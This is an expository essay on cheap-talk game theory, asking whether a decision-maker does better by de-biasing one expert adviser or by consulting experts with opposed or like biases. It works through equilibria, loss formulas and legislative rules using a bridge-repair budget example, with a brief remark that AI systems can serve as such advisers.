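# Consulting Oppositely Biased Experts Instead of De-biasing One

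## What a single biased expert withholds

Decision-makers often depend on advice from someone who knows more than they do and wants a slightly different outcome. For example, an official may have to set the budget for repairing a bridge. The right figure could be anywhere from nothing to 12 million, and she has no idea where. The engineer who inspected the bridge knows the exact figure, but he always wants 1 million more than the repair needs because a margin makes his work easier. The official knows he wants the extra million.

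The official can try to change the engineer so that he wants less of a margin. Or she can also consult someone with the opposite bias, such as an auditor who always wants to spend slightly too little, so that each adviser checks the other. Economists and political scientists have studied opposed advisers since the 1980s. Their models now also bear on artificial intelligence, because an AI system can be the adviser and its developer has some control over the direction of its bias. To judge either remedy, one needs to know how much the engineer tells the official when she consults nobody else, which is much less than the size of his bias would suggest.

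### The model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis of this situation. A decision maker chooses an action, y, but the best action depends on a state, θ, that she cannot observe. An expert observes θ and sends her a message before she acts. In the version that most later work uses, θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the decision maker loses (y − θ)², and the expert loses (y − θ − b)². The expert's bias, b, is the action he wants minus the action that is best for her, so it is positive if he wants too much and negative if he wants too little. If 12 million counts as 1, the engineer has a bias of 1/12.

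From here on, loss means the expected squared distance between the action taken and the state, so zero is perfect. With no advice, the decision maker's best choice is the middle, 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The expert's message is cheap talk because sending it has no direct effect on his payoff, nobody can verify it, and it does not bind the decision maker. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, distinguishes cheap talk from related models by who can make promises. Here the decision maker cannot tie herself in advance to a rule for acting on reports, and the engineer lacks what economists call commitment, the ability to fix his rule for answering before he learns the state.

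Two further assumptions are that the expert sees θ without error and that the decision maker knows b. Anything she fails to learn about θ is therefore due to the expert's incentives.

### Why exact honesty unravels

In an equilibrium, the expert cannot gain in any state by sending a different message, given how the decision maker reacts to each one. The decision maker knows which states lead the expert to send each message, draws the right inference from the one she receives, and cannot gain by reacting differently.

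Exact honesty is not such a habit. Suppose the engineer reported the true cost and the official approved whatever he reported. If a repair cost 5 million, he would do better to report 6 million, which would get him exactly the budget he wants. If she anticipated this and subtracted 1 million from every report, he would do best to report 7 million. Whatever discount she applies, he gains by inflating his figure by 1 million more than the discount.

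Wolitzky gives a smaller example in which the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the expert's bias is 3/16. If the decision maker believed every report, an expert who saw state 0 would lie, because the truth would lead to an action 3/16 away from the one he wants, while claiming 1/4 would lead to one only 1/16 away. With a bias of 1/8 or less he would tell the truth, because claiming the next state up would put the action at least as far above the one he wants as the truth would put it below. Honesty is therefore possible when the states are far apart compared with the bias. On a continuous scale, the expert can always find an exaggeration small enough to benefit him, so any bias rules out full revelation, an equilibrium in which the decision maker learns the state exactly.

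### What the expert can credibly say

The expert can still convey less precise information. Suppose his messages can lead to only two actions, one low and one high. He prefers whichever is closer to θ + b, so he wants the low action when the state is below a single cut-off and the high action when it is above. He can therefore tell the decision maker only which side of the cut-off the state is on. The same reasoning applies to any two neighbouring actions in a longer list. Every equilibrium therefore divides the possible states into intervals, and the expert in effect reports only which interval contains the state.

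The number of intervals is also limited. At a cut-off, the action the expert wants sits exactly halfway between the two actions on offer, and it sits b above the state. Since the lower action cannot be higher than the state at the cut-off, the two actions must be at least 2b apart, and only so many actions fit on the line. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

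The engineer can credibly report only whether the repair costs less or more than 4 million. If he says "less", the official approves 2 million, the middle of the range from 0 to 4. If he says "more", she approves 8 million. When the true cost is exactly 4 million, the engineer wants 5 million, and both budgets are 3 million away from that. He prefers the budget of 2 million at any lower cost and the budget of 8 million at any higher cost. He never has a reason to lie, because he wants only 1 million more than the true cost and a lie would change the budget by 6 million.

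The division is lopsided, and the general case shows the same pattern. The decision maker answers each report with the midpoint of its interval. Requiring the expert to be indifferent at every cut-off then makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, as Wolitzky derives. An expert who likes high actions can be fairly precise about low states, where his report goes against his own leaning, and has to be vague about high ones. With N intervals, the n-th cut-off is

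aₙ = n/N − 2n(N − n)b,

a formula that Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, take over from the original analysis. The lowest interval has length 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. That length has to be positive, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

### What the vagueness costs

When the decision maker knows only that the state lies in an interval of length L, she picks the middle and her expected squared error is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L. Adding up L³/12 over all N intervals gives

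loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

N equal intervals would cost the first term; the second is the penalty for their being unequal.

With b = 1/12, two intervals pass the test, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 1/12 is 1/3. Three intervals fail because 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/12 is exactly 1, which would leave the lowest interval with no length. So N is 2, the cut-off is 1/3 (the 4 million of the example), and the loss is 1/48 + 1/144 = 1/36, or about 0.028. Taking the square root and converting back to money gives the official a typical error of 2 million, compared with roughly 3.5 million with no advice. The engineer's advice is therefore well worth having, but the engineer's bias of 1 million still leads to a typical error twice that size.

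The engineer's bias hurts the official's decisions because it leads him to withhold detail. She knows how he leans and corrects for it, so her budgets are right on average, but she lacks the detail to get each one right. If she let him set the budget, every budget would be 1 million too high and the loss would be b², or 1/144, a quarter of the loss when she listens to him and decides for herself.

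The engineer is worse off too. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note in *Noisy talk* that in equilibrium the expert's expected loss equals the decision maker's plus b². The engineer's expected loss is 5/144, but it would be only 1/144 if he always reported honestly and the official could rely on that. Before inspecting the bridge, he would therefore gladly sign an enforceable pledge to report the exact cost, though he would want to break it after the inspection.

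The formulas give the following for other biases, taking the largest N that each bias allows.

| Bias b | Cut-offs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 |
| 1/24 | 0.17, 0.5 | 0.0139 |
| 1/12 | 0.33 | 0.0278 |
| 1/9 | 0.28 | 0.0332 |
| 1/5 | 0.1 | 0.0608 |
| 1/4 or more | none | 0.0833 |

The last row shows the bias at which a lone expert becomes useless. Two intervals require 4b < 1. At b = 1/4 the lower interval shrinks to nothing, and at that bias or any larger one the decision maker does as well by asking nobody. An engineer who always wanted 3 million extra, on a scale of 12 million, could tell the official nothing she should act on, even though he knows the exact cost and she knows his exact bias.

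For a small bias, the largest permitted N is roughly 1/√(2b). Each term of the loss formula is then about b/6, so the total loss is about b/3. The b/3 approximation also works well for larger biases. It is exact at 1/40, 1/24, 1/12 and 1/4, where any smaller bias would allow one more interval, and the true loss is slightly lower between those values.

### Whether the expert and the decision maker find the best equilibrium

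All these figures assume that the two parties reach the most informative equilibrium, which the definition of equilibrium does not require. There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the decision maker ignores all advice. The expert then has no reason to send informative messages, so she is right to ignore them. The loss in this equilibrium is 1/12, whatever the expert's bias.

Economists usually set babbling aside when a better equilibrium exists, and with one expert they have decent reasons to do so. Sobel and Crawford show that, before the expert learns the state, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Wolitzky also describes a test proposed by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, under which an equilibrium is suspect if an expert who sees the lowest possible state would gain by proving it. Babbling fails this test in the bridge case. An engineer who finds that the bridge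 needs no repair wants 1 million but gets 6 million if the official ignores him, so he would rather prove his finding and get nothing. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it gives him 2 million, which is as far from the 1 million he wants as zero is, so he gains nothing by proving his finding.

*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel on which misreporting carries a cost. As that cost shrinks towards zero, the equilibria Kartik singles out approach the most informative one. This is somewhat reassuring, since most people find lying at least slightly unpleasant, but the result also requires extra restrictions on how the parties reason.

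A lone expert can convey slightly more than in the most informative plain-talk equilibrium if the channel occasionally garbles messages, as Blume and colleagues show. With a bias of 1/10 and one message in 126 replaced at random, the loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. Because a message signalling a low state might be an accident, the decision maker responds to it with a somewhat higher action. That is closer to what the expert wants, so he is more willing to admit to low states. Noise even makes some communication possible for biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where plain talk conveys nothing. But at a bias of 1/10 the improvement is only about 3 percent, so the plain-talk figures remain a fair benchmark for a moderately biased expert.

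### Reducing the bias, or adding another expert

In this model, de-biasing an expert means reducing b. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, the decision maker does better as the expert's preferences come closer to her own. The uniform case satisfies those assumptions, and in it, halving the engineer's bias from 1/12 to 1/24 halves the loss from 1/36 to 1/72. Because the loss is close to proportional to b, equal reductions in bias remain about equally useful as b gets small, whereas their benefit would shrink if the loss were b². Reducing a large bias from 0.4 to 0.3 doesn't help a decision maker who consults the expert alone, since he is useless to her until b drops below 1/4.

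Two experts have opposing biases if one wants the action too high and the other wants it too low, like the engineer and the auditor. They have like biases if both want it too high or both want it too low, even if by different amounts. Krishna and Morgan call an expert an extremist if his bias is at least 1/2 in size, and a moderate if it is smaller. An expert with a bias of +1/2 or more would take the highest action, 1, over the correct one in every state, even when the correct action is 0. A lone expert already becomes useless at a bias of 1/4, but the threshold is 1/2 because a moderate who can say nothing credible by himself may still be informative when consulted alongside an opposed expert.

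A given human expert's bias, b, is mostly fixed. The decision maker can choose whom to ask, and perhaps how to pay him, but she can do little about what he wants. An AI system's developer partly chooses b, because the examples and rewards used in training affect which actions the system's advice favours. The developer could in principle use the same means to build an adviser that leans the other way. But training is imprecise, so a developer who aims for b = 0 may produce a system with some other bias without knowing it, whereas the decision maker in the model always knows b and can correct for it.

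## Two opposed experts who report at the same time

Suppose the official also consults the auditor. He has inspected the same bridge and knows the exact cost, but he always wants to spend 1 million less than the repair needs, so his bias is −1/12, while the engineer's is +1/12. Each man writes down a figure without seeing the other's, and the official reads both together. She can now notice a lie, because two honest reports would be identical. The benefit to her depends on what the experts expect her to do when the figures differ.

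### Two committee members under an open rule

Political scientists first studied this problem in legislatures. Members of a committee usually know more about the effects of a bill than the rest of the chamber does, and they often want something different from it. Yet the US House of Representatives regularly votes under procedures that stop it from amending a committee's bill, even though a majority could refuse those procedures. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, offered an explanation by comparing an open rule, under which the chamber may pass any alternative, with a closed rule, under which it must choose between the committee's bill and the status quo. Under the open rule, the chamber uses whatever the committee reveals to rewrite the bill, so the committee stays vague and has little reason to study the subject. A chamber that gives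 up its right to amend lets the committee benefit from what it knows, and may get better-informed laws as a result.

That model had one committee with a single view. In 1989 the same two political scientists published a version with two committee members whose biases are equal and opposite. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) restates this version in the form of the bridge example. The two members, with biases +b and −b, observe the state exactly and send their messages at the same time to the legislature, which is the decision maker. The 1989 article also considered a modified rule, under which both members propose bills and the legislature picks one of the two or the status quo.

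In the open-rule equilibrium that Gilligan and Krehbiel found, the legislature believes the members when their reports agree. When the reports disagree, it ignores them and takes the action 1/2, as it would with no advice. Either member can therefore get 1/2 by contradicting the other.

For the bridge, this means that any disagreement leads to a budget of 6 million. If the repair costs 3 million, the engineer wants 4 million. Honesty gets him 1 million too little and contradicting the auditor gets him 2 million too much, so he is honest. The auditor wants 2 million and has even less reason to cause a dispute. But if the repair costs 5 million, the engineer wants 6 million and can get it by contradicting the auditor, so the official cannot learn that the cost is 5 million. The engineer starts to be tempted at a cost of 4 million, where honesty and a dispute both leave him 1 million from what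 he wants. The auditor is similarly tempted at costs between 6 and 8 million.

So the official learns the exact cost if it is below 4 million or above 8 million, and she approves 6 million for everything in between. In general, this equilibrium reveals every state that is at least 2b away from 1/2 and blurs the states closer to the middle. Adding up the squared errors over the blurred stretch gives

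loss = 16b³/3.

With b = 1/12 the loss is 1/324, a ninth of what it was when the official consulted the engineer alone, and her typical error falls from 2 million to about 0.67 million. Halving both biases cuts the loss by a factor of eight, so small biases do very little damage. The blurred stretch widens as b grows, and at b = 1/4 it covers the whole range, leaving the official no better off than if she had consulted nobody.

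### What the closed rule changes

Under the closed rule, only one of the two members proposes a bill. The other gives a speech, which can inform the legislature but does not add to its options. Suppose the engineer makes the proposal and the budget stays at 6 million if the official rejects it.

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's closed-rule equilibrium, the engineer asks for and gets 1 million more than the repair needs whenever the cost is below 5 million or above 9 million. The auditor accepts this because an objection would leave the budget at 6 million, which he likes even less. When the cost is between 5 and 7 million, the budget stays at 6 million. When it is between 7 and 9 million, the auditor's threat to object forces the engineer to compromise. If the repair costs 8 million, the auditor wants 7 million and would rather have 6 million than anything above 8 million. The engineer therefore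 proposes 8 million, although he would like 9 million.

Gilligan and Krehbiel split the legislature's loss into two parts. If X = y − θ is the error in the action, then

loss = Var(X) + (E[X])².

The first part of the loss comes from what the legislature fails to learn, and it hurts everybody. The second comes from a systematic tilt towards what the proposer wants. Under the open rule there is no tilt, because the legislature can correct for it. Under the closed rule the engineer's budgets are too high by about 0.67 million on average, but they vary less than under the open rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that a restrictive rule gives the legislature more information but tilts policy towards the proposer.

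Whether the legislature should accept the closed rule depends on the bias. At b = 0.1, Battaglini and colleagues put its loss at 0.0053 under the open rule and 0.0073 under the closed one. At b = 0.2, the closed rule does better, with a loss of 0.0187 compared with 0.0427 under the open rule. By their formulas, the two losses are equal at b = 1/8, so the official, whose advisers have smaller biases of 1/12, should keep her freedom to choose any budget.

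### An action that neither liar would have wanted

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, reexamined the same model and reached a different conclusion. They showed that the legislature can learn the state exactly under both the open and the modified rule, but never under the closed rule.

Krishna and Morgan's open-rule result differs from Gilligan and Krehbiel's only in how the decision maker reacts to disagreement. If both experts always report the truth, disagreement has probability zero, so the decision maker cannot use Bayes' rule to interpret it, and the definition of equilibrium lets her believe anything about the state. Gilligan and Krehbiel made the simplest assumption, that she learns nothing from a disagreement, while Krishna and Morgan chose her beliefs so that neither expert gains by lying.

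Suppose the auditor reports 0.50 and the engineer reports 0.55. If only one of them lied, there are two possibilities:

- The state is 0.50 and the engineer exaggerated. He wants 0.50 + 1/12, so he prefers any action between 0.50 and about 0.67 to the one he would have got by telling the truth.
- The state is 0.55 and the auditor understated it. He wants 0.55 − 1/12, so he prefers any action between about 0.38 and 0.55 to the one he would have got by telling the truth.

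The decision maker cannot tell which of these happened, but if she picks an action outside both ranges, below about 0.38 or above about 0.67, neither expert could have gained by lying. In money, the auditor has reported 6 million and the engineer 6.6 million, so the official approves either 4.6 million or less, or 8 million or more. Suppose she approves 8 million. If the true cost is 6 million and the engineer inflated it, he wanted 7 million and is 1 million away from that, the same distance as if he had been honest. If the true cost is 6.6 million and the auditor understated it, the auditor wanted 5.6 million and is much worse off than if the report had been honest.

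Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give the general condition for honest reporting. Both experts are willing to report the truth if and only if, after every possible pair of different reports, the decision maker takes an action that neither expert, if he were the one lying, would prefer to the result of telling the truth. They also point out that any equilibrium in which she learns the state has an equivalent one in which both experts report it truthfully, so it is enough to consider honest reports.

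The official has to go outside the two reports only when the engineer's figure is above the auditor's by less than 2 million. If the engineer reports a lower figure than the auditor, each expert's figure differs from the other's in the direction he dislikes, so she can safely approve anything between the two. If the engineer's figure is at least 2 million above the auditor's, she can approve either figure, because the gap is too large for the engineer to have gained by overshooting or the auditor by undershooting.

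The experts also gain from this arrangement. The engineer's expected loss falls from 5/144 to 1/144, so the auditor's presence gives him the same benefit as the enforceable pledge he would gladly have signed.

The closed rule prevents this because the proposer can always propose the status quo, which leaves the legislature no choice. If the repair costs 5 million and the existing budget is 6 million, the engineer can propose 6 million and get exactly what he wants, whatever the official believes. Therefore, even in the best closed-rule equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan found, the legislature misses the right action in most states within 2b of the status quo. With the status quo at 1/2, the losses for three sizes of bias are as follows.

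| Experts and procedure | b = 1/12 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, open rule | 0.0278 | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| Two opposed, open rule (Gilligan and Krehbiel) | 0.0031 | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Two opposed, closed rule (Gilligan and Krehbiel) | 0.0054 | 0.0073 | 0.0187 |
| Two opposed, closed rule (Krishna and Morgan) | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0107 |
| Two opposed, open rule (Krishna and Morgan) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

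Two opposed experts beat one in every row. How much de-biasing them helps depends heavily on which open-rule equilibrium one expects. A smaller bias always helps in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, but in Krishna and Morgan's the decision maker's loss is already zero at b = 0.2, so reducing the bias further gains her nothing.

### How large the biases can be

The engineer and the auditor each have a range of tempting actions twice as long as their own bias. If the two lengths add up to no more than the whole scale, the ranges cannot cover it, and some action is always left for the decision maker to use. On the interval from 0 to 1, she can therefore learn the state exactly whenever the sizes of the two biases sum to at most 1/2. Ambrus and Takahashi derive this from their test, which generalises a result for the line in Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*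 (2002). The condition does not depend on how likely the various states are, so the result does not require every cost to be equally probable.

For opposed experts on this interval, the condition is also necessary. Suppose the engineer wants 3.6 million too much and the auditor 3.6 million too little, so their biases are ±0.3. The auditor reports 5.4 million and the engineer 6.6 million. If the engineer lied, the true figure is 5.4 million and he gains from any budget above it. If the auditor lied, the true figure is 6.6 million and he gains from any budget below it. Every possible budget would therefore reward a lie by at least one of them. Ambrus and Takahashi show that in such cases there are two ranges of states such that, in any equilibrium, the decision maker's error stays above some fixed minimum throughout at least one of them.

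Only the sum of the biases matters, so a fairly small bias on one side makes up for a large one on the other. An engineer who always wants 4 million extra has a bias of 1/3 and is useless to the official when consulted alone. Consulting only the original auditor would leave her with a loss of 1/36. Their biases sum to 5/12, so she can learn the exact cost by consulting both.

Battaglini found that when a decision has several dimensions, full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict of interest, provided that nothing limits the possible states. Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military. The policymaker can take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure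 from the left-wing one, so that each reports only on the matter where he is not biased. If the two figures add up to more than the budget, she cannot follow both, because spending on healthcare cannot be negative. In this example she can safely respond by spending everything on healthcare, since neither analyst could gain by lying to bring that about, however large his bias. With other biases, or other limits on the possible states, there may be no single response that deters both experts from lying, and Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation then fails once the biases are large enough.

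### Krehbiel's objection

Krehbiel thought the experts' signals were much less plausible in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium than in the earlier models, and the bridge example shows why one might agree. Given figures of 6 million and 6.6 million, most officials would approve something like 6.3 million. In this equilibrium the official has to approve, say, 8 million, which is right only if she believes the repair costs about 8 million on average. She must therefore think both experts lied, although a lie by only one would explain the two figures. She must also think so after a very ordinary dispute, in which the expert who likes to spend gives a slightly higher figure than the expert who likes to save. Even if the figures were 6 million and 6.01 million, she would have to move almost 2 million away from both.

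Ambrus and Takahashi also worry about such beliefs and propose a stricter test, which requires the decision maker's action to change only slightly when two reports differ slightly. With opposed experts on a single scale, no equilibrium that reveals every state can pass this test, because even a tiny disagreement rules out every action within nearly 2b of the reports. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, obtain a more favourable result for decisions with several dimensions. In their setting, where the decision maker is unsure of both the direction and the size of the biases, small lies need only small punishments whenever full revelation is possible. This result does not help the official, who has only one number to choose.

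Krehbiel's other objection was that studies of Congress had found restrictive rules more often where committees were more divided. This fits more easily with his and Gilligan's account, because if an open rule already revealed everything a divided committee knew, a chamber would not need to restrict its own amendments to learn more.

The evidence on rules seems to me the weaker half of the objection.

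Battaglini and colleagues describe the findings as conflicting and note that field data seldom include what the committee members privately knew. A chamber may also restrict amendments for reasons unrelated to information, such as preserving a bargain between factions or helping party leaders control the agenda.

Gilligan and Krehbiel's own equilibrium is implausible in the same way in places. If the auditor reports 1 million and the engineer 1.1 million, their official ignores both figures and approves 6 million. Krishna and Morgan's official needs to approve no more than 3 million. Before anyone inspects the bridge, all three parties also prefer the equilibrium that reveals everything, which gives them some reason to settle on it.

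But the official cannot commit herself to the odd reaction. Once she sees figures of 6 million and 6.6 million, 6.3 million will look sensible, and an engineer who expects her to split the difference will inflate his figure. Both experts will therefore reveal everything only if they are confident that she will do something that looks strange. Without that confidence, a loss of zero is her best case, and Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1/324 is a more cautious estimate. Laboratory subjects came closer to the cautious pattern. An expert who makes an honest mistake would also trigger the same reaction as one who lies.

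### Two experts who lean the same way

Suppose the official instead consults the engineer, who wants 1 million extra, and a building contractor, who wants 5 million extra. Both want to spend too much, and they again report at the same time. This time she has an easy rule for disagreements, which is to believe the lower figure.

If the repair costs 5 million and the engineer says so, the contractor cannot raise the budget. The official ignores a higher figure, and a lower one takes the budget further from what the contractor wants. The same holds for the engineer if the contractor is honest. Neither can gain by lying alone, so honest reporting is an equilibrium and the official learns the exact cost. If both experts wanted to spend too little, the official would believe the higher figure instead.

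Ambrus and Takahashi prove that this works for any two experts biased in the same direction, however large their biases. Two extremists can be made truthful if both want far too much, but not if their biases are opposed. The rule also avoids most of Krehbiel's objection, because the official always approves a figure that one of the experts gave her, and a small disagreement changes the budget only a little.

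This is consistent with Krishna and Morgan's statement that every equilibrium is inefficient when a committee is homogeneous, because a homogeneous committee in this literature is a single expert. The lower-report rule needs two separate reports from experts who do not coordinate on the same exaggeration.

When two experts report simultaneously, the official can learn the full truth even if their biases are not opposed. This requires a second informed report and a response to disagreement that rewards neither expert. Such a response is easy to find when the experts are biased in the same direction, and harder when their biases are opposed. But an engineer and an auditor with opposed biases have less to gain from agreeing on a lie, because any budget that one of them prefers to the truthful one is worse for the other.

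## Two opposed experts who speak in turn

The official cannot always keep her advisers apart. The auditor may publish his figure before the engineer has written anything, or both may sit in the same meeting, where one has to speak first. The second expert then knows what the first has claimed and can decide whether to support or attack it.

Krishna and Morgan analysed this case in *A Model of Expertise* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2001). The first expert gives his advice in public, the second hears it and gives his own, and then the decision maker acts. Everything else is as before.

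When the experts report simultaneously, one who lies can assume the other will still report honestly, because the other cannot see the lie. When they report in turn, the second expert sees the first report and responds in whatever way suits him. This can help or hurt the official, depending mainly on whether the two experts are biased in opposite directions.

### Why the official no longer learns everything

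In the first case, the engineer wants 1 million extra and the building contractor wants 5 million extra. When they reported simultaneously, the official could learn the exact cost by believing the lower figure. Now suppose the repair costs 5 million and the engineer speaks first, saying 6 million. The contractor could expose him by saying 5 million, but he wants a budget of 10 million, so he has no reason to. He says 6 million or more, the official believes the lower figure, and the engineer gets exactly the budget he wanted. For the rule to work, the contractor would have to commit to honesty in advance, which he cannot do.

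Opposed experts fail for a different reason, and only when the cost is near one end of its range. Suppose the auditor speaks first and wants a budget 1 million below the cost, the engineer speaks second and wants 1 million above it, and the official always ends up with the exact cost. When the repair costs 11.5 million, the auditor wants 10.5 million and is tempted to say 11.4. To deter him, the engineer must have some reply to "11.4" that brings the budget to at least 11.5 million. The official would never approve more than 12 million, since no repair costs more than that. But the engineer would then use the same reply when the cost really is 11.4 million and the auditor is being honest, because he wants 12.4 million and prefers any budget between 11.5 and 12 million to the correct one. The official therefore cannot always get the exact cost, because either the auditor can understate it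 or the engineer can overturn an honest report.

Krishna and Morgan prove that no equilibrium with one round of advice reveals every state, whatever the two experts' biases. How much the official can learn depends heavily on whether those biases run in the same direction or in opposite directions.

### Like biases: the second expert is redundant

Krishna and Morgan work through a case with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. On the bridge's scale, the engineer now wants only 0.3 million extra and the contractor about 1.3 million. The engineer speaks first.

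If the official consults only the engineer, he can tell her whether the cost is below 1.2 million, between 1.2 and 3.6, between 3.6 and 7.2, or above that, which gives a loss of 0.0083. The contractor alone would only tell her whether it is above or below 3.33 million, for a loss of 0.0332. If neither man knew about the other, she could combine their answers and reduce the loss slightly, to 0.0081. But they do know about each other, so the engineer would sometimes exaggerate. The contractor's cut-off at 3.33 million would lower the budget that follows the engineer's second answer from 2.4 million to about 2.27 million. If the engineer saw a cost just under 1.2 million, he would now prefer that budget to the 0.6 million he would get by answering honestly.

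In the best equilibrium in which both experts' advice matters, the cut-offs are at 0.17, 1.53 and 4.1 million. The engineer is responsible for the first two and the contractor for the third. The official still distinguishes four ranges, but the top one now runs from 4.1 to 12 million, and her loss is 0.0247, three times what it was when she listened to the engineer alone.

The contractor can stop the engineer from naming too low a figure, as another equilibrium of the same example shows. There the official approves about 0.03 million for costs below 0.07 million, and about 0.77 million for costs between 0.07 and 1.47 million. If the cost is just above 0.07 million, the engineer would prefer the lower budget, which is closer to the 0.37 million he wants. He does not ask for it, because the contractor would object and the official would then approve 2.77 million, which is much worse for the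 engineer. But the official's problem with the engineer is that he names figures that are too high, and the contractor sides with the engineer on that.

The general argument has the same shape. Take any cut-off between two neighbouring actions and suppose both experts strictly preferred the higher action there. Just below the cut-off, the first expert could recommend the higher action and the second would not stop him, so the cut-off would not hold. The less biased expert must therefore like the lower action at least as much as the higher one. If c is the smaller of the two biases, this means

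aₙ ≤ (aₙ₋₁ + aₙ₊₁)/2 − 2c.

When the decision maker consults only the less biased expert, the same condition holds with equality. A second expert can turn some of the equalities into inequalities, which pushes cut-offs down. Lower cut-offs lengthen the intervals at the top of the scale, which were already too long. The most informative equilibrium is therefore the one in which every equality holds, which is the equilibrium with the less biased expert alone.

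Consulting the contractor as well cannot help the official, but it need not hurt, since there is always an equilibrium in which everybody ignores the contractor. Before anyone inspects the bridge, even the contractor would prefer the official to consult only the engineer, because each expert's expected loss equals the official's plus a constant. Krishna and Morgan compare the effect to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good.

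This proof covers monotonic equilibria, in which a higher state never leads to a lower action. Every equilibrium with a single expert is monotonic, but some with two experts are not, and Krishna and Morgan construct a non-monotonic one with biases of 11/160 and 3/20. On the bridge's scale, the official approves 2.28 million if the cost is between 1.2 and 3.36 million, but only 1.77 million if it is between 3.36 and 4.08 million. In that second range, all three people would prefer 2.28 million. The first expert recommends the lower figure anyway because, if he recommended 2.28 million, the second would disagree and get the budget up to 8.04 million.

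The official's loss in this equilibrium is 0.027, compared with 0.022 if she consulted the less biased expert alone. One example does not show that every such equilibrium is bad for her, but the gap in the proof is small. Krishna and Morgan show that if the more biased expert speaks first, all equilibria in the uniform case are monotonic.

*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, models a different way of using the advice and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, a second expert can be useful even if he is as biased as the first or more so, and the decision maker prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. The finding that the contractor is redundant therefore applies when experts give their advice openly and in turn, and the official remains free to choose any budget.

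### Opposing biases: each cut-off supports the other

The engineer wants 1 million too much, and the auditor wants 1 million too little. Consulting either one alone leaves the official with a loss of 0.0278. The simplest way to consult both is to ask each man one question.

The engineer says whether the repair costs more or less than 2.67 million, and the auditor says whether it costs more or less than 9.33 million. In the model, these cut-offs are 2/9 and 7/9. The official approves the midpoint of the range that the two answers indicate, which is 1.33 million, 6 million or 10.67 million.

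Neither cut-off would be credible without the other. If the official consulted only the engineer, she would approve 7.33 million, halfway between 2.67 and 12, when he said "more than 2.67 million", and 1.33 million when he said "less". At a cost of 3 million he wants a budget of 4 million, which is closer to 1.33 million than to 7.33 million, so he would falsely say "less". With the auditor there to report very high costs, the official approves only 6 million when the cost is 3 million and the engineer says "more". That is closer to what he wants than 1.33 million is, so he tells the truth. The same reasoning applies in the opposite direction to the auditor at a cost of 9 million, where the engineer's cut-off raises the budget that follows "less than 9.33" from 4.67 to 6 million.

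The loss in this equilibrium is 0.016, and the official's typical error is about 1.5 million instead of 2 million. The equilibrium works in either order, as long as the official responds to the contradictory pair of answers ("less than 2.67" and "more than 9.33") by approving 6 million. That matters to an official who does not control who speaks first. Krishna and Morgan mention equilibria of this kind in response to the concern that their results depend on the order of speaking.

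### A rule for overruling the first expert

The official can do far better by letting the second expert challenge the first one's exact figure. Suppose the auditor speaks first and names a cost. The official follows him unless the engineer replies with a figure at least 2 million higher, in which case she follows the engineer.

The threshold comes from the engineer's interests. If the auditor has told the truth, the engineer would gain from any increase of less than 2 million, because it would bring the budget closer to the extra 1 million he wants. The official therefore ignores increases below 2 million. She accepts a larger one, because the engineer would have no reason to ask for it if the auditor had told the truth.

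Suppose the repair costs 5 million, so that the auditor wants 4 million and the engineer wants 6 million.

- If the auditor honestly says 5 million, the smallest reply the official will accept is 7 million. That is as far from what the engineer wants as 5 million is, so he gains nothing by objecting.
- If the auditor says 4.5 million, the engineer can get 6.5 million by naming it. He prefers that to 4.5 million and objects. The auditor, who hoped to save half a million, ends up 2.5 million above the budget he wanted.
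- If the auditor says 3.5 million, any reply from 5.5 million upwards will be accepted, and the engineer gets exactly the 6 million he wants.
- If the auditor says more than 5 million, he raises the budget himself, which is the last thing he wants.

The auditor therefore tells the truth, and the engineer confirms it. The official learns the exact cost.

This stops working when the repair costs more than 10 million. To keep the engineer from overturning an honest report of 10.5 million, the official would have to reject any reply below 12.5 million, and she would never approve 12.5 million. She would therefore ignore anything the engineer said, and the auditor could safely understate the cost. So in this range the auditor says only that the cost is above 10 million, and the official approves 11 million. The auditor would not claim a lower cost, since that would let the engineer push the budget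 above 11 million.

Krishna and Morgan call this equilibrium semi-revealing. If the second speaker has a bias of b, the decision maker learns every state up to 1 − 2b exactly and knows nothing more about the states above it. Her uncertainty is confined to a stretch of length 2b, so

loss = (2b)³/12 = 2b³/3.

With b = 1/12, the loss is 1/2592, or about 0.0004. The official's typical error is about 0.24 million, compared with 2 million when she consults the engineer alone. The loss is an eighth of that in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium for simultaneous reports, although simultaneous reports can also produce full revelation.

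A lone expert's highest cut-off is below 1 − 2b, whatever the number of intervals, so the decision maker always learns more in the semi-revealing equilibrium than she would from the second speaker alone. Both experts also prefer this equilibrium in advance. The next table compares the two losses as the second speaker's bias grows.

| Size of the second speaker's bias | Loss if consulted alone | Loss with an opposed expert speaking first |
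|---|---|---|
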